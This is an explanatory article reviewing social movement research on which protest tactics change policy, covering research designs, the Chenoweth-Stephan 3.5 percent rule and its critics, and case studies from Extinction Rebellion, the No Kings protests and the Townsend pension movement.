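# Which protest tactics change policy: the evidence from social movement research

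## How researchers test whether a protest changed a policy

Social scientists who study social movement outcomes examine how protest and organized campaigning affect public opinion, elections and government policy. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (2010), by Amenta, Caren and colleagues, defines political movements as people and organizations that mobilize ordinary citizens for sustained political action, to overcome a lack of power and change society through the state. This definition includes lobbying and lawsuits as well as marches and civil disobedience. A campaign is a series of linked actions that organized people take toward one stated political goal. A tactic is a type of action within a campaign, such as a march, strike, boycott, blockade or lobbying visit. Conventional tactics, such as permitted marches and petitions, are lawful and cause little interruption. Disruptive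 tactics, such as road blockades, interrupt other people's activity or damage property without injuring anyone.

Some scholars credit movements with most important political change, while others think they rarely count for much beside other political actors and institutions. The dispute persists partly because policy is made by executives, legislators, administrators and judges, and many other people press on them at the same time as movements do. To claim that a protest had an effect is to claim that the change would not have come without it. Researchers can only estimate this, because they cannot observe what would have happened without the protest. Even cases that look plain are open to doubt. In 1995 Shell announced that it would destroy the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, German drivers went to other filling stations, sales dropped,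 and Shell gave up the plan within weeks. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998), a review of the field, points out that nobody can exclude in advance that a third party, such as a politician, caused the reversal.

### Gamson's 53 groups

Systematic work on outcomes began with the sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson drew a random sample of 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945, followed each one, and scored it on two measures. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. It won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained something during the challenge or its aftermath. Gamson called the result full response if a group won both, preemption if it won only new advantages, co-optation if it won only acceptance, and collapse if it won neither.

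Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. Groups also did better if they had a centralized, bureaucratic organization and no internal factions, or if they used violence or other disruption. Groups that were targets of violence did worse. Gamson printed his data in the book, so others could reanalyze them, and most of the reanalyses that Giugni describes confirmed the main findings at least in part. The important exception was Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis, which found that organization and tactics had no effect on success and that national crises largely explained its timing.

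Researchers also had trouble judging whether a group had succeeded. A group with sweeping aims may achieve none of them and still win a good deal for its members, and its constituents may gain things it did nothing to obtain. Amenta and colleagues cite American affirmative action rules, which benefited Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians although the organizations representing them had made little effort to get the rules. Most researchers now study a group's effect on a particular outcome instead of labeling the group a success or failure.

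### What a study can measure

Which outcome a researcher picks matters a great deal, because a protest can move one and leave the next untouched.

- Salience is how important or present an issue is in people's minds, as distinct from which side they take. Researchers read it from Google searches, from social media posts, or from surveys that ask people to name the country's most important problems.
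- Opinion is the side people take when a survey asks about a policy.
- Votes include voter registration and turnout as well as the parties' shares.
- Legislators' behavior covers the bills they propose, the hearings they hold and how they vote.
- Laws passed are the outcome most campaigns demand. The content of a law matters here too, since a legislature can pass a bill after emptying it.
- Implementation is what officials do with a law or program after its adoption.

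Amenta and colleagues divide law-making into agenda setting, the content of the bill, passage and implementation, and conclude from the research up to 2010 that protest has most influence at the agenda stage. Later stages can undo an earlier win. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports that case studies of American police reform found pervasive gaps between the policies cities adopted and what they carried out. It also reports that the party in control of the state legislature affects whether local reforms survive.

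Few studies cover more than one or two of these outcomes. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) covers more, using the same set of American protests to study tweets, Google searches, policy views, election results, and the policies that politicians proposed and adopted.

### Routes from protest to policy

A strike or boycott works by making it more expensive for the target to hold out than to concede, even if the target doesn't change its mind. In their review, Amenta and colleagues call this protest for threat. They contrast it with protest for persuasion, such as a large peaceful march, which is meant to win over bystanders and, through them, the politicians who need their votes. Politicians care about changes in opinion mainly when those changes may affect the next election, so raising turnout among people who already agree can influence them as much as changing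 minds. Amenta and colleagues also note that politicians are typically much more afraid of being voted out because of a movement than of having it occupy their offices.

Legislators may also learn from a protest what the public has experienced or how much it cares. All of these routes work better with press and television coverage, since few people see a protest in person. Coverage can also put an issue on the agenda before anyone has changed their position on it. Protests may affect the participants too. Someone who goes to a march may meet new people, start going to meetings regularly, and some years later register voters or run for office.

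These routes can work against one another. A blockade imposes costs and attracts cameras, but it may also annoy bystanders whom a march would have won over. In work from the 1970s that Giugni summarizes, Paul Schumaker found that coercive tactics worked better when the conflict stayed between the protesters and their target, and worse once the wider public became involved. How well any route works may also depend on who holds office and how open institutions are to the movement, a view called political mediation. A frightened official can react within days, but a trained organizer may take a decade to have an effect, which a study that ends a month after the march will miss.

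### Lohmann's signaling model

In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann worked out the informational route mathematically. In her model, a leader must choose between keeping a policy and changing it, but the relevant information is scattered among private individuals. In a hypothetical case, a mayor must decide whether to close a chemical plant. No single resident knows whether the plant is harmful, but each has some private evidence. One has a child with a cough, another has seen dead fish, and another has noticed nothing wrong. Joining a march would take each of them an afternoon.

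Committed opponents of the plant march whatever they have seen, because they hope to push the mayor into closing it. Committed supporters stay home even if they have seen dead fish, because they don't want the mayor to learn of the harm. Many moderates care too little to spend an afternoon marching. The rest, whom Lohmann calls activist moderates, would keep a safe plant and close a harmful one, and they care enough to act. They march only if what they have seen points to harm, so the number of them who march is in effect a count of bad experiences.

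The mayor sees only the total turnout, but she has a rough idea how many committed opponents live in town, and she subtracts them. Suppose she expects 300 and will close the plant if she estimates that more than 400 activist moderates took part. A crowd of 350 leaves 50, so she does nothing. A crowd of 900 leaves 600, so she closes the plant. In a town with 1,000 committed opponents, even a crowd of 1,100 would leave only 100 and change nothing. A politician therefore learns less from habitual protesters, whom she expects to turn out anyway, than from people who do not usually march.

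One objection is that nobody should march at all, because each person would rather let others bear the cost. This is the free-rider problem. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, answered with a small example. Ten people would each gain 1 if a regime fell, and it falls if at least three of them revolt. Each has a private cost of joining, somewhere between 0 and 1. A person's choice decides the matter only if exactly two of the other nine join, so she joins if the probability of that exceeds her cost. If everyone joins whose cost is below some cutoff *c*, then *c* must satisfy

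*c* = 36 × *c*² × (1 − *c*)⁷

which has three solutions in the relevant range: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.28. At the first, nobody moves because nobody expects anyone else to. At the last, nearly three of the ten turn out on average, and all of them are acting in their own interest. Lohmann conceded that the real challenge for such theories is the turnout of thousands or millions, and in crowds of that size one person's chance of being decisive is minute. So the model is on weaker ground about why people march than about what a politician can learn from them. For the second purpose it is enough that moderates march more readily when they have seen harm.

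The model's main historical application is East Germany. People demonstrated in Leipzig on thirteen consecutive Mondays in the autumn of 1989. More than 300,000 took part on November 6, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. Lohmann (1994) interpreted these and later Monday demonstrations, forty-two in all, as a cascade in which each crowd made public a little more of what citizens privately knew about the regime, until the regime was no longer viable. On this account, turnout then fell as there was less left to reveal. But *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (Lohmann 1994) showed that where a vote already captures part of what people know, protest beforehand can add noise and make the result worse.

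Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested whether politicians interpret crowds in this way by giving Belgian politicians news items about a protest and varying its features. The number of participants and their unity changed the politicians' own opinions most. The effect of numbers fits the model, but the experiment did not track what the politicians later did in parliament.

### Selection bias

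Protests often happen where and when change was already likely, so researchers can credit a protest with a change that would have happened anyway. This error is called selection bias. In an invented example, two counties, Ashford and Barton, are considering a proposal to clean up their rivers. In May, 2,000 people rally for it in Ashford and nobody rallies in Barton. Polls taken before the rally can show whether more residents already supported the proposal in Ashford than in Barton.

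| County | April | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashford (rally in May) | 54% | 60% | +6 |
| Barton (no rally) | 44% | 45% | +1 |

A researcher who had only the June poll would estimate that the rally raised support by 15 points. But 10 of those points were already there in April, before the rally, because Ashford is the kind of place that holds rallies for clean rivers. Comparing how much support changed in each town gives an estimate of 5 points. Suppose, though, that a factory spilled dye into Ashford's river on May 1, and that the spill prompted the rally and would have raised support by 4 points on its own. Then the rally added only 1 point, and both estimates were too high.

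A protest's effect can look larger than it is because places that have protests differ from places that don't. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, an earlier version of their paper, Gethin and Pons (2024) found that tweets on a movement's issue rose more in counties that had a protest. Those counties also differed from the rest in how they voted and in their shares of Black residents and college graduates. Once the researchers allowed for different trends in different kinds of county, the estimate fell to 23 percent of its original size. Publication bias can further distort the evidence, because studies that find an effect are published more easily than studies that find none.

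### Research designs

The best test would assign protests to counties at random, which nobody can do. A natural experiment uses something outside anyone's control, such as the weather, to mimic random assignment. If that outside factor is unrelated to local politics, the places it affected and the places it did not affect should be alike on average, and a later difference between them is evidence that the protests had an effect. Researchers have to argue that this condition holds, because the data cannot fully prove it.

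An instrumental variable is an outside factor that changes protest size and is assumed to affect the outcome only through that change. Researchers usually use rain on the day of a planned rally. If rain keeps 500 people at home and support is half a point lower in the rained-on towns, the researcher infers that 1,000 marchers raise support by one point. The estimate fails if rain affects support in some other way, and it applies only to people whom rain keeps at home.

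Difference-in-differences, the calculation that gave 5 points for Ashford, compares the change over time in places with more protest and places with less. It removes any fixed difference between the places, but not the effect of an event like the spill, which affects one place at the same time as the protest. Researchers guard against that by choosing comparison places carefully. *Do political protests mobilize voters?* (Engist and Schafmeister, 2022), a study of Black Lives Matter, compared monthly voter registration across 2,136 American counties using a matched control group. Its results contrast with earlier studies that reported substantial mobilization.

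An event study tracks an outcome at short intervals before and after a date to show whether it changed abruptly and whether the change had already begun. It can't separate a protest's effect from the effects of other events on the same date. American views on race shifted after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, but the killing and news of it could have shifted them without any protest. Gethin and Pons therefore ran a separate analysis of protests that no sudden event had triggered, such as the Women's Marches, which organizers had planned months ahead.

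National data can show an effect that reaches every county equally, which local comparisons miss. Suppose there was no spill in Ashford, but the rally led the evening news and raised support by 3 points in every county in the country. Support would rise from 54 to 57 in Ashford and from 44 to 47 in Barton. Because the increase would be the same in both, a researcher comparing them would wrongly conclude that the rally had no effect. The Floyd protests present the same problem. Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman found that racial attitudes moved in a liberal direction across the whole country, and no more in areas with more protest than elsewhere. A county comparison cannot show whether Floyd's killing alone caused this shift or the protests also changed attitudes through national television, since either would produce the same pattern.

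In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of a protest and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, differences in the answers come from the descriptions. Leuschner (2024), for example, gave 1,124 Swedish local politicians protest scenarios that differed in who was protesting and what they demanded, to test whether politicians respond more readily to people like themselves and to demands they already share. The method cannot show whether a real protest would have reached these people, how long an effect lasts, or whether it would change what anyone does.

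Many of the largest policy changes took years and happened only once, so researchers study them through archives. According to Amenta and colleagues, a historian who claims a movement had influence must show that it changed political leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes of key legislators, or the speed or manner of implementation. Letters, testimony and memoirs can provide this evidence. They are less useful for judging what would have happened without the movement, so the stronger studies compare two or more similar places where the same movement organized differently or used different tactics.

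## Campaigns to bring down governments and the 3.5 percent threshold

The finding that activists quote most often comes from research on campaigns to bring down governments. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to replace a government, end a foreign occupation or secede from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Stephan and Chenoweth expanded the article into a book in 2011. In 2013 Chenoweth added the 3.5 percent threshold, the claim that no government has withstood a campaign whose peak participation reached 3.5 percent of the population. Climate activists and opponents of Donald Trump's administration have since taken up the figure.

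### What counts as a campaign and as a success

The two researchers built a dataset called NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes). To count as a campaign, a movement had to keep up visible action toward a political goal, whether for days or for years. It also needed identifiable leaders, which ruled out spontaneous riots. They left out campaigns for social and economic reform, including the American civil rights movement, so NAVCO contains almost no evidence on how a movement changes a policy while the government stays in place.

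Stephan and Chenoweth took most of their violent campaigns from the Correlates of War, a catalogue that includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They drew the nonviolent campaigns from the literature on civil resistance, checked each case against encyclopedias and case studies, and then asked experts which campaigns were missing. Many movements use both violent and nonviolent methods, as the African National Congress did in South Africa. Stephan and Chenoweth labeled a campaign nonviolent if it was entirely or mainly nonviolent, and violent if it used a significant amount of violence.

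A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated objective within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. A campaign that won large concessions but not its full goal was a limited success. All others were failures, including those still under way in 2006, such as the West Papuan struggle against Indonesia. The book's limit was only one year from the peak of activity, according to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists. Any cutoff produces some odd results. The First Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, counts as a failure at its 1990 peak, although it ended with the Oslo Accords of 1993. A campaign that wins free elections counts as a success even if a new strongman later cancels the next ones.

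Each campaign appears in the data only once, in the year it peaked. The researchers acknowledged that this limits them to tentative claims about cause, since nobody can tell from a single year whether the crowds grew before or after the government weakened.

### Why nonviolent campaigns might win more often

Chenoweth and Stephan's main explanation is participation. Many more people can stay home from work, boycott shops or stand in a square than are able or willing to join an insurgency, which can require learning to shoot and deciding that killing is justified. A campaign that includes dockworkers, teachers and civil servants can also pressure a government in more places than a guerrilla force can. Some organizers lower the barrier further by making protest enjoyable. Chenoweth told the economist Paul Krugman, in *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, that festive events draw more people to campaigns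 because they reduce fear.

Governments may also find unarmed people harder to repress. A president can try to justify sending troops against guerrillas by calling them terrorists. If troops fire on unarmed students, soldiers may refuse orders, bystanders may join the protest and other countries may impose sanctions. Researchers call this backfire. Officials are probably also more willing to bargain with, or defect to, people who are not trying to kill them.

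The 2008 article's tests supported only part of this explanation. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times likelier to succeed fully than violent ones. When security forces refused orders on a large scale, a campaign's chances of success more than quadrupled. But nonviolent campaigns were not significantly likelier to cause such refusals once the researchers controlled for other factors, and international sanctions made no difference. Repression hurt nonviolent campaigns less than armed ones but did not help them, a weaker result than backfire would predict. The explanation therefore depends mostly on participation, and the later argument over the statistics is largely about how to treat participation.

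### The failures that nobody recorded

Stephan and Chenoweth's list of campaigns probably contains too many successes, because nonviolent campaigns that the police crush in their first weeks rarely enter the historical record. They called this the major limitation of their study and tried to reduce it by asking experts about forgotten failures.

Dworschak (2023) argues in *Civil resistance in the streetlight* that reporters and historians notice armed rebellions whether they win or lose, but often notice peaceful ones only if they grow. Fabrice Lehoucq had already found 13 overlooked cases in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied in 2016 that the first version of the NAVCO dataset had missed some campaigns, but that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for including them. Alexei Anisin argued that NAVCO also omits many successful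 violent revolutions, which would likewise make nonviolent campaigns look more successful by comparison.

Christoph Dworschak reran the book's eight main statistical models using its published data and code. He got the same estimates, but in three of the models the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. The book marked those three estimates as highly significant, but according to a footnote, the marks referred to nonviolence and crowd size taken together.

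His main test used a model covering the 134 campaigns with complete data. Of these, 29 of 50 nonviolent campaigns succeeded (58 percent), against 23 of 84 violent ones (27 percent). The model adjusted for the type of government, the country's size and military strength, repression, and the campaign's goal and number of participants. After those adjustments, the odds of success were about 2.6 times as high for nonviolent campaigns, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 7.4. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the data could not quite rule out that there was none. When the model also allowed for differences between continents and decades, the ratio fell to about 1.5, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.9.

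Dworschak next added invented nonviolent failures to the data, modeled on real ones that the analysis had dropped. In most of his 10,000 simulations, one extra failure was enough to make the result miss even the lenient 10 percent standard of significance. But the result was already close to that line, and one more failure lowers the raw success rate only from 58 to 57 percent. Erasing the original gap between 53 and 26 percent would take about a hundred more nonviolent failures, which would double the list of nonviolent campaigns, and Lehoucq found only eight when he searched South America. So the statistical certainty is fragile, but the raw gap would remain even if many failures were missing from the data.

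Some armed failures are missing too, because the Correlates of War excludes groups that the army destroys before 1,000 people have died. Max Abrahms, whose work the 2008 article cites, found that terrorist groups achieved their policy aims only 7 percent of the time. If NAVCO included more small armed groups, the success rate for violent campaigns would probably fall as well.

The 134-campaign model is also likely to give weak results because it holds the number of participants constant, in effect comparing a boycott of 50,000 people with a guerrilla army of 50,000. If nonviolence works mainly because far more people will join a boycott than an army, this comparison removes most of the advantage it is meant to measure. When Dworschak left out the number of participants, the estimated advantage grew and withstood more added failures, but it was still vulnerable to unmeasured factors. For example,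 if people march when a government looks shaky and take up arms when it has closed off every other option, marchers would win more often even if marching itself contributed nothing.

Dworschak wrote that the results might at most indicate that violent and nonviolent campaigns are equally effective, which would still make civil resistance a viable alternative to fighting. He considered the evidence stronger for the narrower claim that nonviolent campaigns more often lead to democracy and that the resulting democracies last longer.

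### Riots inside nonviolent campaigns

A campaign can count as nonviolent in NAVCO even if many of its members threw stones. Kadivar and Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, pointed out that Chenoweth and Stephan used two definitions of violence. In their book's case studies, Chenoweth and Stephan treated sabotage and stone throwing as violence, and argued that Palestinian stone throwing had harmed the Palestinian cause. In their statistics, violence meant armed insurgency, because most of the violent cases came from the Correlates of War. They therefore counted campaigns as nonviolent even when protesters rioted or had fistfights with the police.

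The 2008 article lists the Serbian uprising that removed Slobodan Milošević in 2000 among successes for nonviolent methods. *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy*, an essay in the left-wing American magazine *Convergence*, describes how protesters there also broke through police lines with a bulldozer, ransacked state television's headquarters and set fire to the parliament building. Its author, who worked through NAVCO as a graduate student, reports that nearly all the "primarily nonviolent" uprisings included riots, vandalism or fights with the police.

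Kadivar and Ketchley studied whether unarmed collective violence helps or hurts democratization. They defined it as physical damage to people or property that groups of civilians cause without firearms or explosives. Using a computer-coded record of protest events in Reuters reports, they followed 103 nondemocracies from 1990 to 2004. Riots were associated with later liberalization and had no significant association with later losses of political freedom. Kadivar and Ketchley also examined about eighty transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2010 and found that rioting, street fighting or property destruction was common in them. In Egypt in 2011, residents attacked police stations in their own neighborhoods, which tied down police who would otherwise have been sent against the crowds in the squares.

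Riots may break out because a regime is already losing control, in which case they would precede liberalization without causing it. The Egyptian case is better evidence of causation because it shows how the attacks could have affected the outcome. Even so, the study weakens one popular reading of the 53 percent figure, that even minor property damage dooms a movement. The figure comes from comparing mostly unarmed uprisings with wars. Chenoweth's later work, as the Commons Library summarizes it, is somewhat closer to the critics' view. It finds that organized armed violence seems to reduce an otherwise nonviolent movement's chances, while the effect of unarmed violence is ambiguous.

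### The replication dispute of 2026

In spring 2026, the political scientists Crabtree and Holbein (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the book's statistical evidence as a whole was not very strong. They reported that the book had presented some results in ways that made the data seem to favor civil resistance when they did not. They also found that modest, reasonable changes to the models altered the results, and that unmeasured differences between campaigns could explain them.

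Critics also objected to the book's use of instrumental variables, which Chenoweth and Stephan had adopted because movements may choose nonviolence where they are likely to win anyway. Charles Crabtree and John Holbein called the assumptions implausible and the estimates unstable, and Dworschak had earlier seen the same weakness. A valid instrument must affect an uprising's success only through its tactics, but the book's instruments included the country's democracy score and national power, which plausibly affect success whatever tactics the uprising uses.

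Chenoweth and Stephan answered on August 26, 2026 with a working paper called *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*. The two pairs disagree about how strong a conclusion the cross-national evidence can support. Crabtree and Holbein dispute the claim that nonviolence has a strong advantage under all conditions, but they wrote that their findings are not evidence that it backfires. Chenoweth had already accepted that the data missed some campaigns and that the effects of unarmed violence are unclear. The original finding still has some outside support, including a study led by Ilker Kalin and described in Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026), which found that nonviolent movements win more often and faster than violent ones.

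In the best list available, mostly unarmed campaigns won about twice as often as armed ones. These raw success rates do not establish that any given movement would double its chances by putting down its weapons. The comparison also has little practical use for a movement that does not plan to take up arms, since it does not help it choose between a march, a strike and a petition.

### Where the 3.5 percent figure came from

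The threshold grew out of *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995), in which the political scientist Mark Lichbach suggested that no government could survive if 5 percent of its population mobilized against it. Chenoweth tested this figure against the NAVCO data and presented a lower one, 3.5 percent, in a 2013 TEDx Boulder talk. In a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview, *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change*, Chenoweth said that this share of the population "guarantees a successful campaign."

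The 3.5 percent figure refers to participation in one peak event, usually the largest mass demonstration. For armed campaigns, it refers to the maximum number of fighters. Chenoweth did not add up everyone who took part over the course of a campaign or count people who supported it from home. According to the Commons Library, Chenoweth saw three ways an event this large could bring about change. It disrupts the economy and the government's work, shows the wider public that the cause is popular, and persuades members of the elite that the movement has reached a critical mass, so they begin to defect.

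Many of the underlying counts are rough estimates, particularly for the early twentieth century, and a small error can move a campaign across the 3.5 percent threshold. Convergence gives the example of the First Intifada, the eleventh-largest campaign in the data as a share of population. The estimate for its peak year is 150,000 people, or 3.45 percent of Palestinians. Another 2,000 protesters would have put it over the threshold, but they are very unlikely to have ended the Israeli occupation, and no one could count a crowd that accurately.

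### How much ten campaigns can prove

If the First Intifada ranked eleventh, just below the 3.5 percent threshold, only ten campaigns in the original data were larger. All ten succeeded, but ten cases are too few to rule out a fairly high risk of failure.

If the true failure rate for campaigns of this size is *p*, and one campaign's result does not affect another's, the probability that all ten succeed is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. With a failure rate of 10 percent, all ten would succeed about 35 percent of the time, so ten successes are not enough to rule out that rate. Statisticians usually find the highest plausible rate by setting the probability equal to 5 percent and solving for *p*, which gives 26 percent. A common shortcut for this 95 percent upper bound is to divide 3 by the number of cases, which gives 30 percent here and becomes more accurate as the number grows. It would take about 60 campaigns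 without a single failure to show with the same confidence that fewer than 5 percent of such campaigns fail.

Researchers have since identified campaigns that passed the threshold and still failed. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (first circulated in 2020), reported that the 2011–2014 uprising in Bahrain decisively failed although more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Saudi troops had entered the country in March 2011 to support the monarchy. The other usually cited exception is the armed revolt in Brunei in December 1962, which British forces put down. Brunei then had fewer than 100,000 people, so a few thousand fighters were enough to pass the threshold.

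| Campaigns above 3.5 percent | Failures | Observed failure rate | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| 11 | 1 (Bahrain) | 9% | 36% |
| 12 | 2 (Bahrain and Brunei) | 17% | 44% |

The table includes only the original ten campaigns and the exceptions. Counting any campaign since 2006 that passed the threshold and won would lower the figures in the last column. However, the calculation treats the campaigns as independent. If several of the ten belonged to a single wave, as the East European revolutions of 1989 did, the ten provide less evidence than ten separate cases would.

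Another problem is that the 3.5 percent threshold came from the same data it describes. The largest failed campaign in the original list involved 3.45 percent of the population, so there were no failures above 3.5 percent. In any list of campaigns, unless the largest one failed, every campaign above some size will have succeeded, even if size had only a slight effect. A fair test would set a threshold in advance and check it against new campaigns. Lichbach's 5 percent rule comes closer to meeting this standard, but Bahrain is an exception to it as well.

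### Large crowds as a symptom of strength

Most successful campaigns never reached the threshold. In Dworschak's group of 134 campaigns with crowd estimates, 52 succeeded, and at most ten of those can have passed 3.5 percent, so at least four in five successes were smaller. Chenoweth makes the same point about mass nonviolent movements in the 2024 paper. A movement that treated 3.5 percent as a minimum would rule out the sizes at which most successful campaigns won.

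Larger campaigns succeed more often, but there are several possible reasons. Big crowds may frighten a government into yielding. People may also join in large numbers because the government is already giving way and protest has become safer. In that case, a campaign's largest demonstration may come days before a dictator's fall without being its main cause. The NAVCO dataset has a single entry for each campaign, so it cannot be used to separate these two explanations.

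The same factors may produce both large crowds and victory. In the paper, Chenoweth writes that momentum, organization, strategic leadership and the ability to keep going are probably as important as numbers and often come before them. Chenoweth gave the Harvard Gazette the example of South Africa, where organizers in the Black townships prepared for a long struggle by stocking food and other necessities and even planning for Christmas gifts. A movement that can do this can probably also draw a large crowd, but drawing one after a month of online publicity doesn't show that a movement could sustain a long struggle.

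The 3.5 percent figure describes campaigns whose organizers had never heard of it. People who set out to reach it may choose the easiest way, which is to publicize a single day of protest very widely. Chenoweth has said that no one knows whether the rule will hold then, especially if movements skip the training and community organizing that earlier ones needed to assemble such crowds.

Demonstrations are only one of the tactics in these campaigns. On the Harvard podcast PolicyCast, Chenoweth said there is no evidence that nonviolent protests succeed on their own, as distinct from wider nonviolent resistance. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports on later work by Chenoweth and others, which found that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than mass demonstrations do, and that leadership and skills training sometimes matter more than money.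 This fits the argument about costs, since a dock strike may cut off a government's revenue within a week, while a Saturday rally takes nothing from a government that is prepared to ignore it.

### The falling success rate since 2010

Governments have become better at surviving these campaigns. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth leads at Harvard's Ash Center, estimates that about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy since 2010 have failed. This change is hard to see in averages over longer periods. In a 2016 Diplomatic Courier article, Chenoweth put success rates for 1900 to 2015 at about 50 percent for nonviolent campaigns and 25 percent for violent ones. The 90 percent figure covers only movements for democracy, so it is not directly comparable with those rates. The Commons Library reports that success rates have fallen for both nonviolent and violent revolutionary movements,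 which suggests that the cause lies mostly with governments or the wider world rather than with nonviolence.

One explanation is that regimes have adapted their methods of repression while the theory of nonviolent struggle has gone out of date. *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, makes this argument and notes that movements that topple a dictator struggle to secure democracy afterwards. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, likewise lists governments' greater capabilities among the reasons for pessimism.

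Better record keeping may explain part of the fall. Phones and social media now preserve evidence of small protests that would have left no trace in 1930. If researchers now count more of the campaigns that fail early, the measured success rate will drop even if movements do as well as before. This would also mean that the older 53 percent was too high, as the critics of NAVCO suspected. Better record keeping seems unlikely to account for all of the fall to 10 percent, but nobody has shown how much it explains.

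### Extinction Rebellion and the use of the rule in democracies

Extinction Rebellion, a climate group founded in Britain in 2018, built its strategy partly on the 3.5 percent figure. It argued that if this share of the population joined in civil disobedience, the government would have to act on climate change. In Britain that would have meant about 2.3 million people.

Kyle Matthews criticized this reasoning in *Social Movements and the (mis)use of Research* (2020). He mainly objected that Extinction Rebellion had applied evidence about one kind of struggle to another. The campaigns behind the figure tried to remove rulers or occupiers, usually undemocratic ones, while the climate activists wanted an elected government to adopt particular policies. Chenoweth has also warned that the findings may not apply to reform movements whose goals differ from those in the dataset.

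Campaigns to oust a dictator and campaigns to change policy in a democracy differ in how they work as well as in their goals. A dictator depends on soldiers and officials who may switch sides once they think he will fall, and a huge crowd can quickly convince them that he will. A prime minister in a democracy can lose office at the next election, so her reaction depends on how she expects the other 96.5 percent to vote. She may also reasonably assume that most of the marchers never voted for her party. Climate policy, moreover, has no single decisive event like a dictator fleeing the country. Parliament would have to pass many laws, and officials would have to carry them out for decades after the protests ended.

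A protest by 3.5 percent of a democratic country's population might still change policy, and politicians would surely notice it. But NAVCO contains almost no such cases, so the claim that it would succeed rests on analogy with campaigns to bring down governments. How the public responds to disruption, such as Extinction Rebellion's road blockades, is a separate question.

### The No Kings protests

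The 3.5 percent figure drew new attention in the United States in 2025, when opponents of the second Trump administration organized nationwide "No Kings" protests. The first was in June, on Trump's birthday and the day of a military parade in Washington. Convergence puts its turnout at nearly 2 percent of the population, which made it one of the largest protests in American history, and reports that a second round in October came slightly closer to the threshold. That threshold is about 12 million people, so the June protest, at a little under 7 million, would have had to be about three quarters larger to reach it.

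These totals add up many rallies held on the same day. They fit Chenoweth's idea of a peak event only if a coordinated day of action counts as a single event, which seems reasonable. It is harder to say what success would mean. The protesters wanted to stop the president from extending his power and to reverse particular policies, such as immigration raids. Few were calling to overthrow the government by any means other than elections. The essay in Convergence notes that the Los Angeles protests against immigration raids that summer would not have counted in NAVCO, because they did not openly seek to bring down the government. By that reasoning, most of the No Kings rallies would not count either. Its author expects that nothing would happen automatically if the next protest drew 12 million people.

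A more relevant comparison may be with countries whose elected leaders have begun to dismantle democracy. According to Harvard Magazine, researchers at the V-Dem Institute in Sweden studied 96 such episodes between 1900 and 2019 and found that nearly 70 percent of the countries fell into authoritarian rule. Most of those that did so in the last 30 years later reversed course. These figures suggest that a movement like No Kings faces a difficult task, but they can't be used to measure how much it changes the odds, because they include countries both with and without large protests.

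The organizers have not relied on crowds alone. Ezra Levin is a co-founder of Indivisible, one of the main groups behind the No Kings protests. In September 2026, he discussed the 3.5 percent rule and plans for the next protest with Chenoweth in *How a movement can check an authoritarian, with Erica Chenoweth* (Levin, 2026). The program also covered election messaging, Supreme Court reform and how to prevent sabotage after the vote.

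## Old-age pensions, the Vietnam War and the US Congress

Most movements in democracies want a law from a government that they expect to stay in office. Researchers have studied Congress's response to two American movements, the 1930s campaign for old-age pensions and the protests against the Vietnam War, in enough detail to distinguish some of the stages of law-making.

### The Townsend Plan

In September 1933 Francis Townsend, a California physician, published a letter in his local newspaper proposing a way out of the Great Depression. The federal government would pay a pension to every American over sixty who agreed to spend the money by the end of the month, and a national sales tax would cover the cost. Townsend first suggested $150 a month, which was more than the median family's income, according to Brownlee's review of a book on the movement. The demand later rose to $200. Supporters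 formed about 1,000 Townsend clubs by the end of 1934, mostly in California and the West, and the organization claimed about two million members at its peak in 1936.

Congress passed a much smaller measure. The Social Security Act went through the House by 372 votes to 33 and the Senate by 77 to 6, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on August 14, 1935. It set up a federal pension that workers would earn through payroll taxes, with no monthly payments due until 1942. It also created Old Age Assistance, which gave states federal money for pensions to old people in need. The federal government paid half of the first $30 a month of each pension. Old Age Assistance was the main support for the aged for the rest of the decade and into the 1940s.

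Old people gained even though the movement did not win its own demand. The sociologist Edwin Amenta argues in *When Movements Matter* (2006) that the Townsend clubs supplied the political impetus behind old-age policy in its formative years and pushed the country toward a welfare state for the old. Researchers who take this view judge a movement by the collective benefits it wins, which go to a whole group whether or not its members took part. A widow who had never been to a Townsend meeting could draw the same pension as a club's treasurer. Amenta and colleagues also distinguish benefits that continue until they are repealed, such as a pension program, from one-time symbolic gestures that legislatures make to reassure voters.

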